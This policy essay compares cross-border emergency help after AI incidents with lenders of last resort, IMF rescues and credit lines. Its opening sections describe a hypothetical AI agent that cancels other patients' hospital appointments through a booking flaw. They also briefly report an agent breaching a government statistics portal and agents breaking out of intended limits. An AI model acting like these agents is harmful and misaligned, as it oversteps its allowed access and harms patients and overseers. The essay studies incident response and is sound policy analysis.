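# Emergency help between states after AI incidents, compared with lenders of last resort

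## Cross-border AI incidents and the help a state might need

A cross-border AI incident occurs when an AI system developed, run or controlled in one country causes, or nearly causes, serious harm in another. Governments have started to write rules for reporting such incidents. They have done much less to prepare for cases where the affected country lacks the means to stop the harm.

In a hypothetical case, a company in country B sells an AI agent, software that carries out a multi-step task by itself, including logging in to websites and filling in forms. Customers use the agent to find earlier medical appointments, and it runs on rented servers in country C. The hospitals in country A share an online booking system with a flaw that lets the agent free a slot by cancelling another patient's appointment. Thousands of copies are running for different customers. By noon the cancellations have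 overwhelmed the system, and clinics no longer know who is due that afternoon. No hospital in country A bought the agent or has a contract with the company.

Country A is the affected state, where the harm occurs. Country B is the home state, which has legal authority over the developer, and country C is the host state, where the computers running the system are located. B and C are the same country when a company runs its agent in its own data centres at home. If servers in several countries share the work, there are several host states. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, the non-profit's account of a closed meeting of 36 experts in London in December 2025, describes this pattern, in which an incident in one country stems from a model built in another and run on infrastructure in a third.

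A can take the booking system offline, go back to paper and restore the previous day's appointments from a backup without outside help. But the agent is still running, and the cancellations may resume as soon as the hospitals reconnect. To find out whether they will, A's investigators need the agent's activity records, which the company in B holds. These show the instructions the agent received, the steps it took and the accounts it used. The investigators also need people who know the model well enough to explain the behaviour and judge whether a changed instruction would end it, and most of these experts work for the company. Finally, A needs the help of someone with authority over the servers in C, because no court or minister in A has that authority.

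In *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) give these shortages general names. A country has an information gap when the data needed to understand an event lie in several jurisdictions. It has a response capacity gap when it lacks the resources or expertise to respond, and an enforcement capacity gap when it cannot compel a developer based elsewhere to fix the problem. The hospital case has all three, and the host state makes the enforcement gap worse because A would have to persuade two foreign governments instead of one.

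A may face an earlier obstacle, since on the first morning the failure looks like any other outage. According to The Future Society, investigators frequently cannot tell which AI system was involved, how someone had modified it, or where else it is in use. This judgement comes from a discussion among specialists rather than a count of cases, but it fits the hospital example well enough, because A cannot ask B for the company's records until it knows that a company is involved.

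### Incident, emergency and crisis

Regulators and researchers have not settled on one definition of an AI incident. For dealings between states the obvious candidate is the wording of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy democracies, because its drafters wrote it to work across jurisdictions. As Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, set it out, an AI incident is an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four kinds of harm:

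- injury or other harm to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of the laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

The hospital case qualifies as a disruption of infrastructure, and as harm to health once a patient misses treatment, even if nobody intended it. The OECD uses the term "AI hazard" when harm could plausibly follow but has not, and *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) classes near misses as hazards. The definition of a cross-border AI incident given at the start includes near misses, so in that respect it is broader than the OECD's "AI incident". Including them is useful because A would want the same records and the same specialists if it learned of the flaw the day before the cancellations began.

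The OECD definition covers very small events as well as very large ones, so it is little help in judging when a country needs outside help. Perset and Aranda come closer by defining an "AI disaster" as a serious incident that disrupts the life of a community or society and "may test or exceed its capacity to cope, using its own resources". They adapted this from United Nations and Red Cross definitions of disaster. It fits AI imperfectly, because an event far short of a disaster can still exceed what a state can do alone. Country A may have plenty of engineers, money and hospital beds and still fail to stop the agent because it lacks one company's records.

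Nguyen's 2025 scale for The Future Society, which Gomez and colleagues adopt, sorts events by speed and spread. An incident, in the scale's narrower sense, is limited in scope, does not spill over and causes repairable damage. An OpenAI agent's 2026 breach of Australia's Medicare statistics portal, which Fischer and Presta (2026) describe in *AI Goes Off Script*, is probably an example. An emergency moves faster and calls for immediate intervention, by the country's own government or by others. The hospital case is an emergency while the cancellations continue. A crisis is the worst stage, with large-scale harm that often crosses borders or sectors. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the London policy institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) give the example of several major AI providers failing at once and bringing down the banks, health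 services and food distributors that depend on them.

The stages matter for planning emergency help because demand for it changes from one to the next. In a contained incident, A can wait for the company's own report. In an emergency, help becomes less useful every hour. In a crisis, many affected states would want the same few specialists on the same day, so a team large enough for any single request could be far too small for all of them.

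### What makes an incident cross-border

One way to decide whether an incident is cross-border is to count the countries where harm occurs. The European Union's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, does roughly this, with a criterion for incidents that affect two or more member states. The hospital case is domestic by that count, since every patient who lost an appointment lives in A.

For emergency help, the better test is where the remedy lies. Gomez and colleagues include this test among their escalation criteria, asking whether containing an incident requires action in another jurisdiction. In this case, it requires action in two. The two tests can also give different results when harm crosses borders but each country can end it without foreign help. For example, a faulty AI product might cause trouble in ten countries, each of which can stop it by switching off its own copy.

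The dispute over Grok, the chatbot of the American company xAI, shows the limits of a state's powers when the remedy lies abroad. Grok had produced intimate images of people without their consent, and several governments objected. According to *Grok shows the world what ungoverned AI looks like*, an opinion article in Geopolitical Monitor, Indonesia banned the chatbot but could not compel action anywhere else, and Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, had no authority outside Britain. The article attributes the problem more to missing diplomatic channels than to missing political will. One can doubt that explanation and still accept the legal point that a state can usually shut a foreign system out of its own market or networks but cannot compel action abroad.

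The developer's location helps less when the model has been released as open weights, meaning model files that anyone with enough hardware can download and run. The home state can still question the developer about how the model works, but it cannot make the developer recall the copies or produce records of what a stranger's copy did. A then has to find whoever is running the system, and the host state matters more than the home state.

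### Three kinds of help

Technical assistance means helping to restore services by rebuilding the booking database, closing the flaw and getting clinics back to work. This requires experienced responders, whose time is scarce, but they work in many organisations, including the supplier of the booking software, private security firms, and the incident teams of A and its neighbours. Little of this work depends on knowing the AI model, because a backup restores a database in the same way whether an agent, a criminal or a careless clerk damaged it. Of the three kinds of help, a friendly state could most easily supply this one from its own staff.

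Forensic support means helping to establish what a system did, how, and whether it is still doing it. Outsiders are in a much weaker position here. Developers know how their models behave, and the businesses that deploy them see effects that the developers never see, but The Future Society reports that confidentiality clauses typically keep each side from the other's data. Governments are often no better placed. Wilkinson and colleagues write that private companies control most of the relevant data on what AI systems can do and how they fail, and according to Fischer and Presta, companies now decide how, when and what to report after an AI agent breaks out of its intended limits. EU law requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, but the reports go to the EU's AI Office, so they do not directly help an affected state outside the EU.

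B's government could lend its experts instead. Several countries have AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models. These institutes have no enforcement powers and see unreleased models because companies let them, while the regulators that can enforce rules tend to lack the technical skill. An institute in B could send capable people to A within a day, but they would be guessing without the company's records. To get the records, they would need the company's consent or an order from another part of B's government.

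Compute shutdown means stopping an AI system by halting the computers it runs on or cutting its access to them. In the hospital case, the company in B can disable its own agent by closing the accounts through which it runs, and the operator of the data centre in C can cut off the servers. The company is subject to B's law and the operator to C's, and Country A has no control over either. A can block traffic from the servers at its own networks, which may be enough for a few hours, but traffic can arrive by another route. A request to C is also more awkward than a request for engineers, because C has suffered no harm, the same machines may be serving other customers, and C's officials would have to act quickly on a foreign government's report of a fault they cannot see.

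### A job that no institution has

Could a provider, meaning a state or institution that gives emergency help, stand ready to supply these kinds of help before an emergency begins, as others already do with money or computer security teams? No institution now has this job for AI.

Wilkinson and colleagues reviewed the UN, the OECD, the EU, the G20 and other forums and judged that none yet appears well suited to handling a global AI crisis. The OECD's framework covers incident reporting but, according to Perset and colleagues, gives no specific guidance on corrective action afterwards. Some countries have gone further in their own preparations. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that China classes AI security incidents alongside natural disasters in its emergency planning. One of China's standards committees also issued a guide to emergency response for generative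 AI services in September 2025. Such plans prepare a government for harm at home but create no duty to other states.

Most arrangements between states are still being discussed or proposed. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and for a possible international oversight body. Overseeing AI is a different task from giving emergency help. The United States and China did not join the call, as *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI...* (The Hague Insider, 2026) points out. Their absence matters because one of them would quite likely be the home state in a serious incident. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports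 that American officials announced plans the same month for a US–China incident line on AI risk, though the summit between the two presidents ended without a formal AI agreement. The line would let the two governments warn each other, but it would not by itself give a third country engineers or log files.

Two proposals come closer to filling this gap. A commentary in Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, argued after the February 2026 AI summit in New Delhi for a standing Rapid Response Network among the existing national safety institutes. The Chatham House paper suggests that the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to financial shocks caused by AI. It also suggests that the UN's digital technology office could write protocols for cross-border AI incidents. Neither body has taken on its proposed role.

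There is no existing provider of this help to study, so the evidence has to come from older arrangements for emergencies that one country cannot handle alone. Finance has the longest record. A lender of last resort is an institution that lends in a panic to borrowers who are sound but can find no other lender. The English journalist Walter Bagehot set out the classic rule for how it should act in 1873. Two arrangements do something similar across borders. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to governments that cannot meet their payments abroad, usually on condition that they change their policies. The Federal Reserve, the central bank of the United States, keeps swap lines with certain foreign central banks. It supplies dollars in exchange for the other bank's currency, and the two banks later reverse the trade.

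However, money is easy to lend, and the Federal Reserve can create the dollars it supplies, whereas no provider can create a foreign company's activity records or legal power over servers in another country. The comparison therefore also needs a precedent in which the help consists of skill and information. The networks of computer emergency response teams (CERTs, also called CSIRTs) are one such precedent. These teams handle security incidents for a country or an organisation and pass warnings and technical help to one another across borders.

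## How a lender of last resort works

Banks take deposits that customers can withdraw on any day, and they use most of the money to make loans that borrowers repay over years. This works as long as only a few depositors want their money at once. Diamond and Dybvig (1983), in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity*, showed that even a healthy bank funded this way can collapse because its depositors expect it to. Emergency lending is one way to prevent this.

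### A run on a sound bank

Suppose a bank owes its depositors 100. It holds 20 in cash, and the rest of its assets are loans that will pay 90 when they fall due. If the bank had to sell the loans today, it would get only 60, because buyers know less about the borrowers than the bank does and can see that it is desperate. If depositors leave their money in, the bank's assets are worth 110, enough to repay all of them and leave 10 for its owners. If a run forces it to sell the loans, its assets are worth only 80, which is 20 less than it owes.

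Suppose the bank has 100 depositors with 1 each and pays them in the order they arrive. If they all come today, the first 80 get their money and the last 20 get nothing. A depositor who expects the others to leave their money in the bank can safely do the same, but one who expects them to run should try to get there first. Either expectation comes true if enough people share it, so the bank may survive for decades or fail today with the same loans on its books.

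A run can ruin the bank even if many depositors leave their money in. The bank meets the first 20 withdrawals from cash, but after that it has to sell loans at two-thirds of their eventual value, so every 1 it pays out today costs it 1.5 later. After 40 withdrawals it has sold a third of the loans. The rest will pay 60, just enough for the 60 depositors who waited, so one more withdrawal would leave them short. In a similar example in *Banks and Liquidity Creation*, Diamond (2007) put the tipping point at a little over 56 per cent of depositors. Diamond also explains how a newspaper story can start a run even among people who know it is false, since each may think the others believe it.

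A central bank can end the run by lending the bank 80, with the loans as security. The bank then has 100 in cash and can pay every depositor who asks, without selling anything. When the loans fall due, the bank collects 90 and repays the 80 with interest, and its owners keep the rest. The central bank can accept loans that the market prices at 60 as security for 80 because it can wait for them to pay 90.

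Once depositors know the loan is available, they have no reason to run, and the bank may hardly need to borrow. Diamond and Dybvig make this point about deposit insurance, a government guarantee that depositors will get their money. If depositors believe the guarantee, the government may never have to pay. A lender of last resort can have the same effect in their model, but the model assumes that the bank's loans carry no risk.

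### Illiquid and insolvent

The bank in the example is illiquid, meaning that it is short of cash now although its assets exceed its debts. Suppose instead that its loans will pay only 70, though buyers still offer 60 today. The bank is then insolvent, because its debts of 100 exceed its assets of 90. If the central bank lends 80 as before, the depositors get their 100, but the bank's loans later pay 70 and the central bank is left 10 short. The central bank's loan avoids a forced sale, but it only moves the loss of 10 from the depositors to the central bank.

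If the central bank lends more cautiously, the loss falls on the last depositors instead. With a loan of only 60, the bank can pay out 80, so the first 80 depositors are repaid in full. The central bank later gets its 60 back, which leaves 10 for the other 20 depositors, who lose half their savings. If the authorities had closed the bank on the first morning and waited for the loans to fall due, every depositor would have received 90 per cent.

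*Bank Failures* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026), a review of the evidence from the United States, sets out the general case with two thresholds. Let D be deposits, C cash, and ρ the share of the loans' value that a forced sale destroys. The bank is insolvent if its loans will pay less than D − C, which is 80 in the example. A run can make it fail if the loans will pay less than (D − C)/(1 − ρ), which is 120 when a forced sale destroys a third of the value. Between 80 and 120, the bank is solvent but vulnerable to a run, and an emergency loan can save it without a loss to anyone.

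Few of the banks that failed seem to have been in that range. Correia and colleagues estimate that runs on solvent banks accounted for between 8 and 22 per cent of failures among nationally chartered American banks before deposit insurance. The estimate is 8 per cent if failure itself destroys none of a bank's value, and 22 per cent if it destroys a fifth. Official examiners blamed runs or a shortage of cash for fewer than 20 of more than 2,000 failures, though their records are patchy for the Great Depression, when runs may have done more damage. Healthy banks also suffered runs, but they usually survived because other banks lent to them, investors put in new capital, or they stopped paying out until the alarm had passed.

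### The rule of Thornton and Bagehot

Henry Thornton, a British banker and member of Parliament, worked out most of the theory of emergency lending in 1802. Bagehot gave it its best-known form in 1873. They advised central banks to respond to a panic by lending freely to sound borrowers, on good collateral and at a high interest rate. Collateral is property that the lender can keep if the borrower does not repay.

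A lender of last resort stops a panic by lending freely. In *Lombard Street*, Bagehot (1873) argued that if the Bank of England turned away someone with good security, the news would spread through the money market within half an hour and worsen the alarm. In the panic of 1825, the Bank at first limited its lending, and one politician judged that the country had come within a day of barter. The Bank then reversed course and lent on almost anything of value. Humphrey (1989), in *Lender of Last Resort*, a history of the idea, quotes Bagehot's account, written nearly fifty years after the panic, that it subsided after a day or two of such lending.

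Lending only to sound borrowers limits moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will bear part of the loss. Thornton thought a central bank that relieved every rash bank would encourage more rashness. He proposed letting the rash bank fail and lending to its neighbours so that the failure did not spread. The Bank of England did much the same in 1866, when it refused to lend to Overend, Gurney & Company, an insolvent finance house, and lent heavily to the rest of the market after the firm collapsed.

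Collateral protects the lender, and Bagehot also used it as the test of soundness. He described sound borrowers as "the people who have good security to offer", so the Bank did not have to examine a borrower's whole business in the middle of a panic. He wanted the Bank to accept as collateral whatever lenders accept in ordinary times. In the example, that means valuing the loans at the 90 they will pay, not the 60 that a frightened buyer offers.

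Bagehot called the high rate "a heavy fine on unreasonable timidity". It deters people who want spare cash only for comfort, so the lender's reserve lasts longer. Humphrey adds that it encourages banks to try private lenders first and to repay the central bank quickly. But too high a rate can make a sound bank insolvent. In the example, interest above 12.5 per cent on the loan of 80 would use up the owners' 10.

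Bagehot also wanted the Bank to announce its policy before any panic, and complained that nobody knew which securities it would accept. Such a promise is hard to get right. Diamond and Dybvig point out that banks will take bigger risks if the central bank has to rescue everyone, but that if it keeps the right to refuse, doubts about its willingness to lend can themselves start a run. Strict legal limits don't solve this problem. According to *The Puzzling Divergence of the Lender of Last Resort Regimes* (Awrey, 2020), an 1844 law limited the Bank of England's emergency lending, and the authorities suspended it in each of the three major crises of the next quarter-century. British officials concluded that such limits are not believable in a panic.

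### When nobody can tell who is sound

During a run, a bank whose loans will pay 90 can look the same to the central bank as one whose loans will pay 70. Both might have 20 in cash, deposits of 100 and loans that buyers price at 60. That price could be a third below what good loans will pay or a seventh below what bad loans will pay, and the central bank will learn which only when the loans fall due.

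Experts sometimes disagree for decades about whether a failed bank was sound. The Bank of United States, a commercial bank in New York despite its name, failed after a run in December 1930. The economist Milton Friedman called it a "perfectly good bank". Later researchers, whose work Correia and colleagues summarise, pointed to the bank's large property loans in a falling market and to fraud that had concealed its weakness.

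Credit Suisse is a harder case because it may have been solvent and still impossible to save with a loan. Tucker (2023), in *Regimes for Lender of Last Resort Assistance to Illiquid Monetary Institutions*, a report for the Swiss finance ministry, notes that the bank looked comfortably solvent on its published figures when it collapsed in March 2023. After a series of scandals, customers no longer wanted to deal with it. UBS, the rival that bought it, soon gave up a government guarantee against certain losses, which suggests that UBS had found no shortfall in the accounts. Yet the Swiss central bank lent without specific collateral, under an emergency decree that gave it priority in a bankruptcy. Tucker, a former Bank of England official, could not tell from outside whether Credit Suisse lacked good collateral or the central bank was unable or unwilling to accept what it had.

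A bank's soundness may be easier to judge long before a panic than during one. *Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026), which covers most American commercial banks from 1863 to 2024, finds that simple figures from published accounts predict failures well. Losses typically mount and funding becomes more expensive for years before a bank fails. These patterns help a supervisor decide which banks to worry about, but they do not settle whether a particular bank is sound on a given day, and Credit Suisse's accounts would have been falsely reassuring.

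### What lending can do by itself

Kelly, Arnold and colleagues (2025), of the Yale Program on Financial Stability, surveyed 22 cases from this century in which authorities arranged emergency lending for a single institution they thought too important to fail suddenly. Lending alone did not end the run in any of them. In several, customers kept leaving even though the loan was large enough to cover every payment that could fall due in the short term. The authorities always had to take more fundamental steps as well, such as injecting capital, guaranteeing debts or arranging a merger.

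The survey covers institutions already in too much trouble for ordinary central bank lending to be enough, so it would miss any run that a standing promise to lend had prevented. It does not show that lending to a whole market fails, and Bagehot mainly had that kind of lending in mind. But the evidence on rescuing a single named borrower is discouraging, and it is consistent with the finding that most failed banks had deeper problems than a shortage of cash.

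Kelly, Arnold and colleagues conclude that such loans buy time. They also propose testing an institution's viability instead of its solvency. An institution is viable if it can stay in business once the authorities have taken all the steps they plan. A solvent bank can fail this test if it has lost its customers or its licence, and an insolvent one can pass if new capital is on the way. On this view, only the "lend freely" part of Bagehot's rule still applies when rescuing a single institution. A penalty rate adds to the losses of a bank that is already losing money, and central banks often had to soften harsh initial terms. It is better to impose penalties later, when the authorities restructure the institution.

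### Why no full international equivalent exists

Now suppose the bank is outside the United States and its depositors hold dollars. The central bank there can instantly create 80 units of its own currency, but the depositors want dollars. The central bank can lend the dollars it has saved and try to buy more while everyone else is also selling its currency. Once those dollars run out, the bank fails, even if its loans are sound.

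Tucker explains that only a central bank can act very quickly, because it creates the money it lends, while even a finance ministry has to borrow first. The Bank of England had a version of this power in the nineteenth century. Its notes were legal tender, so holders could use them to pay any debt at home. Bagehot noted that foreign payments were an exception because they required gold, which the Bank could not create.

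In *International Economic Law and the Lender of Last Resort*, Alexander (2006) explains that governments and large banks in poorer countries owe much of their foreign debt in the currencies of a few rich ones, so their own central banks cannot act as lender of last resort for that debt. The IMF lends to such governments, mainly from money its member countries have paid in, but Alexander judged its resources too small for a crisis in a major country. Under a 1962 agreement, the IMF could also ask ten rich countries for extra currency, but any of them could refuse, even when the IMF and most of the others had approved the loan. Alexander proposed making the contributions compulsory after a majority vote.

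The Federal Reserve can create as many dollars as a panic requires, but it is the central bank of one country and provides swap lines only to certain others. The IMF has a duty to nearly every country but cannot create dollars. No institution has both the IMF's reach and the Federal Reserve's power to create dollars, which a full international lender of last resort would need.

### Five conditions, and what they mean for expertise

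The theory suggests that a lender of last resort needs a supply it can expand at once, a test of who qualifies, security against loss, a price, and a promise that people believe in advance. Each of these changes when the lender provides expertise rather than money, as it would if it sent specialists to Country A, where an AI agent is cancelling hospital appointments.

Supply is the hardest feature to reproduce. A central bank can lend 80 to one bank in the morning and 80 to another in the afternoon, but a specialist studying the records of one failure cannot study a second at the same time, and nobody can train a new specialist during an emergency. A provider would be limited in the way the Bank of England was in 1866, when it began with a reserve of about £5.8 million, lent £13 million within days, and needed the government's help. But once a specialist has worked out which instruction makes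 the agent cancel other patients' appointments, every country with the same booking software can use the answer. A provider could therefore spread its findings very quickly, even though its specialists would remain scarce.

Viability is a better test of who qualifies than solvency. The provider could ask whether the affected state would manage by itself after the specialists left. Country A would pass because it has engineers, backups and working hospitals, and lacks mainly one company's records. A country with no incident team of its own might need the specialists for years, which makes it more like the insolvent bank. But the case for turning it away is weaker than in banking. A loan to an insolvent bank mostly moves a loss from one group to another, whereas specialists who stop the cancellations prevent injuries, even if the country cannot repair its booking system afterwards. The provider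 might instead refuse a government that exaggerates an emergency to obtain a foreign company's secrets. It would have little time to spot this, so it would do better to decide in advance which officials may ask for help and what evidence they must bring.

Security also takes a different form, because a provider cannot take back its specialists' work or the information it has shared. Its main risks are that the affected state leaks confidential records or blames the visiting specialists for an outage they were trying to end. Written undertakings on secrecy and legal protection for staff would cover some of this risk. They are weaker than collateral because the provider would have to enforce them after the damage was done, whereas a lender can keep the collateral it already holds. Tucker wants banks to lodge enough collateral with the central bank beforehand to cover all their short-term debts,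 so that nobody has to value it during a run. Governments could likewise sign their undertakings before any incident, when lawyers have time to negotiate them.

Charging a high price for help would discourage frivolous requests, but it would also discourage early ones, and in the hospital case an early call could prevent most of the harm. It would also favour rich countries more than a high interest rate favours rich banks, because a sound bank can pay the interest out of the value the loan saved, while a health ministry earns nothing from getting its appointments back. The bank rescues suggest asking for something in return after the emergency. The affected state might owe a public account of what went wrong, a repair of the flaw, or the loan of its own staff in the next emergency.

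A promise of help is much less effective in an AI incident than in a bank run. Depositors run because they expect other depositors to run, so a believable offer of cash can end a run before the bank has borrowed anything. A promise doesn't stop a faulty AI agent from cancelling appointments, so the provider would have to deliver the help every time, and it would soon become clear if it had offered more than its staff could deliver. A believable promise could still calm the people around the incident. Ministers in neighbouring countries who doubted that anyone would help them might block all of the AI company's services as a precaution, including those that work well, and each ban would make the next government more nervous. To prevent that, ministers would have to know beforehand whom to call and who could refuse them. Under the IMF's 1962 agreement, a country in trouble could not count on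 the money because any of the ten lenders was free to withhold its share.

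## IMF rescues and their conditions

A government that runs out of foreign currency cannot pay for imported fuel and medicine or repay its dollar debts. The IMF's loans to governments in this position usually run for several years and come with conditionality, meaning policy changes the borrower must make to receive or keep the money.

### How a rescue proceeds

A government must first ask the IMF for help. An IMF team then examines its finances, works out how much it needs, and negotiates policies that should let it manage without the IMF later. The government sets out these policies in a letter of intent. According to Alexander's *The Fund’s Role in Sovereign Liquidity Crises*, the finance minister or the head of the central bank signs the letter, and the loan takes effect once the IMF's executive board approves it. The board's directors vote on behalf of all the member countries.

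The IMF pays out only part of the money on approval and the rest in instalments, and its staff regularly check whether the government has kept to the programme. Typical targets are a minimum level of foreign reserves or a ceiling on government borrowing, and the board can waive a missed target. In September 2026, during Sri Lanka's seventh review, the IMF (2026) announced that its team had ended a visit while talks were still open on the policies needed to complete the review.

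Lawyers disagree about whether the letter of intent binds the government. The IMF's board decided in 1979 that the letter is not a contract, so a government that breaks its promises has not breached the IMF's treaty and faces no sanctions. However, Alexander notes that the IMF may refuse to renew the loan or limit what the country can draw in future. The IMF can therefore put pressure on a borrower only while the borrower wants more money.

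The whole process is slow for an AI emergency. In the hospital case, the AI agent had overwhelmed Country A's booking system by noon. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the IMF simplified its procedures and often got emergency money to governments within weeks of a request, a speed it called unprecedented.

### Quotas, votes and limited money

Each member pays the IMF a quota, a sum based mainly on the size of its economy. The quota also largely determines its votes and how much it can borrow. A member can normally borrow up to twice its quota in one year and six times its quota in total, according to the IMF's *Lending*, though the board can approve more in exceptional cases. A simple majority of votes is enough to approve a loan, but the most important decisions need 85 per cent. The United States has about 16.5 per cent of the votes, so it can block those decisions alone. In 2017 a plan for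 a new short-term credit line had broad support on the board but fell short of 85 per cent, according to the IMF's *The 2025 Review of the Short-Term Liquidity Line* (2025).

F&D (2025), the IMF's magazine, compares the Fund to a credit union for countries, with a lending capacity of nearly $1 trillion. Much less is available at any moment, because the IMF has already lent or promised part of it and has not yet called on some of the credit from its members. The IMF's *Request for an Arrangement under the Flexible Credit Line* (2026), a staff report on Chile, estimates that about $246 billion was available for new commitments in July 2026. Five countries owed four-fifths of the outstanding loans from the Fund's main account, and Argentina alone owed about $58 billion.

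A crisis can also reduce the amount the IMF has available to lend. The IMF lends out the currencies of members whose finances are strong, and a member that has to borrow leaves this group. The report on Chile estimated that if Chile drew on its credit line, the Fund's lending capacity would fall by a further $1.2 billion or so because Chile would no longer be a lender. A body that responded to AI incidents with experts lent by its members would have the same problem, since a country with an emergency of its own would call its experts home.

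### Mexico, South Korea and Greece

In December 1994 Mexico devalued the peso, and investors stopped renewing their loans to the government. About $29 billion of short-term debt linked to the dollar was due in 1995, and Mexico had only about $6 billion in reserves. President Bill Clinton asked Congress for $40 billion in loan guarantees. When Congress resisted, the administration committed $20 billion from the Exchange Stabilization Fund, which the US Treasury can use without a vote in Congress. The IMF added $17.8 billion, its largest loan up to then, and other pledges brought the package to about $50 billion.

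Mexico agreed to tight budgets and tight credit. It also routed its oil export revenue through an account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where the United States could take the money if Mexico failed to pay. Output fell by about 6 per cent in 1995, but Mexico was borrowing from private investors again within months and repaid the US Treasury in January 1997, three years early. Of the three rescues, Mexico's came closest to Bagehot's rule of lending freely to a sound borrower on good security.

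South Korea's banks had taken large short-term loans from foreign banks, and in late 1997, after crises in Thailand and Indonesia, the foreign banks wanted their money back. Korea asked the IMF for help on 21 November, and the board approved a loan of $21 billion on 4 December. Money from the World Bank and the Asian Development Bank and pledges from the United States, Japan and other governments brought the package to about $57 billion. In return, Korea raised interest rates, closed weak financial firms and opened its financial markets further to foreigners. The main candidates in that month's presidential election had to promise to honour the deal.

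The announcement did not stop the run. Foreign banks kept withdrawing until the end of December, when the governments of the largest economies pressed them to renew their loans. In the new year, the banks exchanged more than $20 billion of short-term debt for longer loans. As in the bank rescues that Kelly, Arnold and colleagues surveyed, the emergency money only gave time for a more fundamental step. Korea's output fell by about 5 per cent in 1998, then grew by about 11 per cent in 1999, and the country finished repaying the IMF in 2001, ahead of schedule.

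The conditions were more controversial than the loan. The American economist Martin Feldstein argued in 1998 that the IMF should not use a country's emergency to force changes that the country does not need in order to borrow again. Defenders of the programme replied that weak banks had caused the crisis, so reforming them was part of resolving it. This is a good argument for closing failing firms, but a much weaker one for opening markets to foreign competitors.

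In October 2009 a new Greek government announced that the year's budget deficit would be more than 12 per cent of national output, about twice the previous estimate. By the following spring private lenders had almost stopped lending to Greece. In May 2010 the IMF agreed to provide €30 billion, and other euro-area governments €80 billion. In return, Greece promised to cut public pay and pensions and to raise taxes.

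Since 2002 an IMF rule had barred very large loans to a country unless its debt was sustainable with high probability. IMF staff could not say this about Greece. The obvious alternative was to make private creditors accept losses first, but European governments feared that this would start runs on other countries and on banks that held Greek debt. When the board approved the loan, it also changed the rule to allow lending despite such doubts if there was a high risk of the crisis spreading internationally.

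The rescue kept Greece in the euro and gave other countries time to strengthen their defences. But Greek output eventually fell by about a quarter, and in 2012 private creditors had to accept large losses after all. In its own 2013 evaluation, the IMF acknowledged that the delay had let many of these creditors reduce their holdings while official lenders took over the debt. As in the earlier example of a central bank lending to an insolvent bank, the loan moved part of the loss to the lender. Greece missed a payment to the IMF in 2015, though it later repaid the Fund in full. The IMF abolished the exception in 2016.

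### Conditions before or after the crisis

Stanley Fischer, then the IMF's second-in-command, argued in a 1999 article, *On the Need for an International Lender of Last Resort*, that the Fund could act as one even though it cannot create money. He argued that a lender of last resort needs enough money to lend, but can collect it beforehand. It also has to manage the crisis by bringing together governments and private creditors, each of whom would prefer someone else to pay. The end of Korea's run supports this second point, because the foreign banks agreed to stay only when somebody organised them.

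In 2000 the Meltzer Commission, set up by the US Congress to review the IMF and the development banks, proposed a much narrower role for the IMF. Its majority thought that negotiated programmes were slow, intrusive and often ineffective. They wanted the IMF to lend for no more than 120 days, with one renewal, at a penalty rate. To qualify in advance, a country would need well-capitalised banks, a financial sector open to foreign firms, regular publication of its debts and a sound budget. Countries that qualified could borrow at once, without negotiating new policies. The rest would get nothing unless the crisis threatened the world economy.

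Fernández-Arias, in *International Lending of Last Resort and Sovereign Debt Restructuring*, gives a good reason for setting conditions on loans before a crisis. Within a country, regulators can make banks behave prudently, and courts can reorganise those that fail. Nobody has such powers over governments, so loan conditions have to take their place. Precautions demanded after a crisis has begun are of little use, and negotiating them then delays the money.

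The Meltzer plan's weakness is that it depends on the lender being willing to turn countries away. Greece would have failed any serious test in 2010, yet the IMF's members thought that refusing it would endanger everyone else. The commission's exception for threats to the world economy would probably have let Greece borrow anyway. Fernández-Arias also points out that strict entry rules leave most countries without protection, while loose ones force the lender to offer less to countries that deserve more. He therefore proposes several tiers, in which the best-prepared countries get help automatically and others have to meet more conditions after receiving it. The entry test would be easier in a worldwide panic, when even badly run countries may simply be short of cash.

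### The Flexible Credit Line

The IMF tried advance qualification in 1999 with its Contingent Credit Lines, but no country had used them by the time they expired in 2003. The Flexible Credit Line, introduced in 2009, has done somewhat better. A country that qualifies can draw the whole amount at once, at any time during the next one or two years, without new policy conditions. A two-year line includes a review halfway through.

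The test covers nine areas, including public debt, inflation, bank supervision, and the transparency and integrity of the country's data, according to the IMF's *Flexible credit line (FCL)* (2023). A country can be weak in one area and still qualify, but a serious shortcoming normally rules it out unless something else makes up for it. Countries pay a yearly fee of 0.15 per cent on the part of the line up to twice their quota, 0.30 per cent on the part between two and six times their quota, and 0.60 per cent on anything above that. In August 2026 Chile obtained a line of about $11.8 billion, five times its quota. At these rates it pays about $28 million a year to keep the line available.

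Only seven of the IMF's 191 members have held this arrangement. Banco de la República's *Flexible Credit Line by the International Monetary Fund*, a guide from Colombia's central bank, lists six that had done so by mid-2025: Mexico, Colombia, Chile, Peru, Morocco and Costa Rica. The seventh, Poland, had one from 2009 to 2017. Most treat the line purely as insurance. Mexico has had one since 2009 and has never drawn on it. It has reduced the line from $61 billion in 2019 to the $24 billion that the IMF (2025) approved in November 2025.

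A promised credit line uses up lending capacity even if the country never borrows, because the IMF subtracts undrawn lines from what it can offer to others. In July 2026, Flexible Credit Lines made up about 43 per cent of the commitments in the IMF's main account. A provider of emergency help after AI incidents would likewise have to keep specialists in reserve for the countries it had promised a team.

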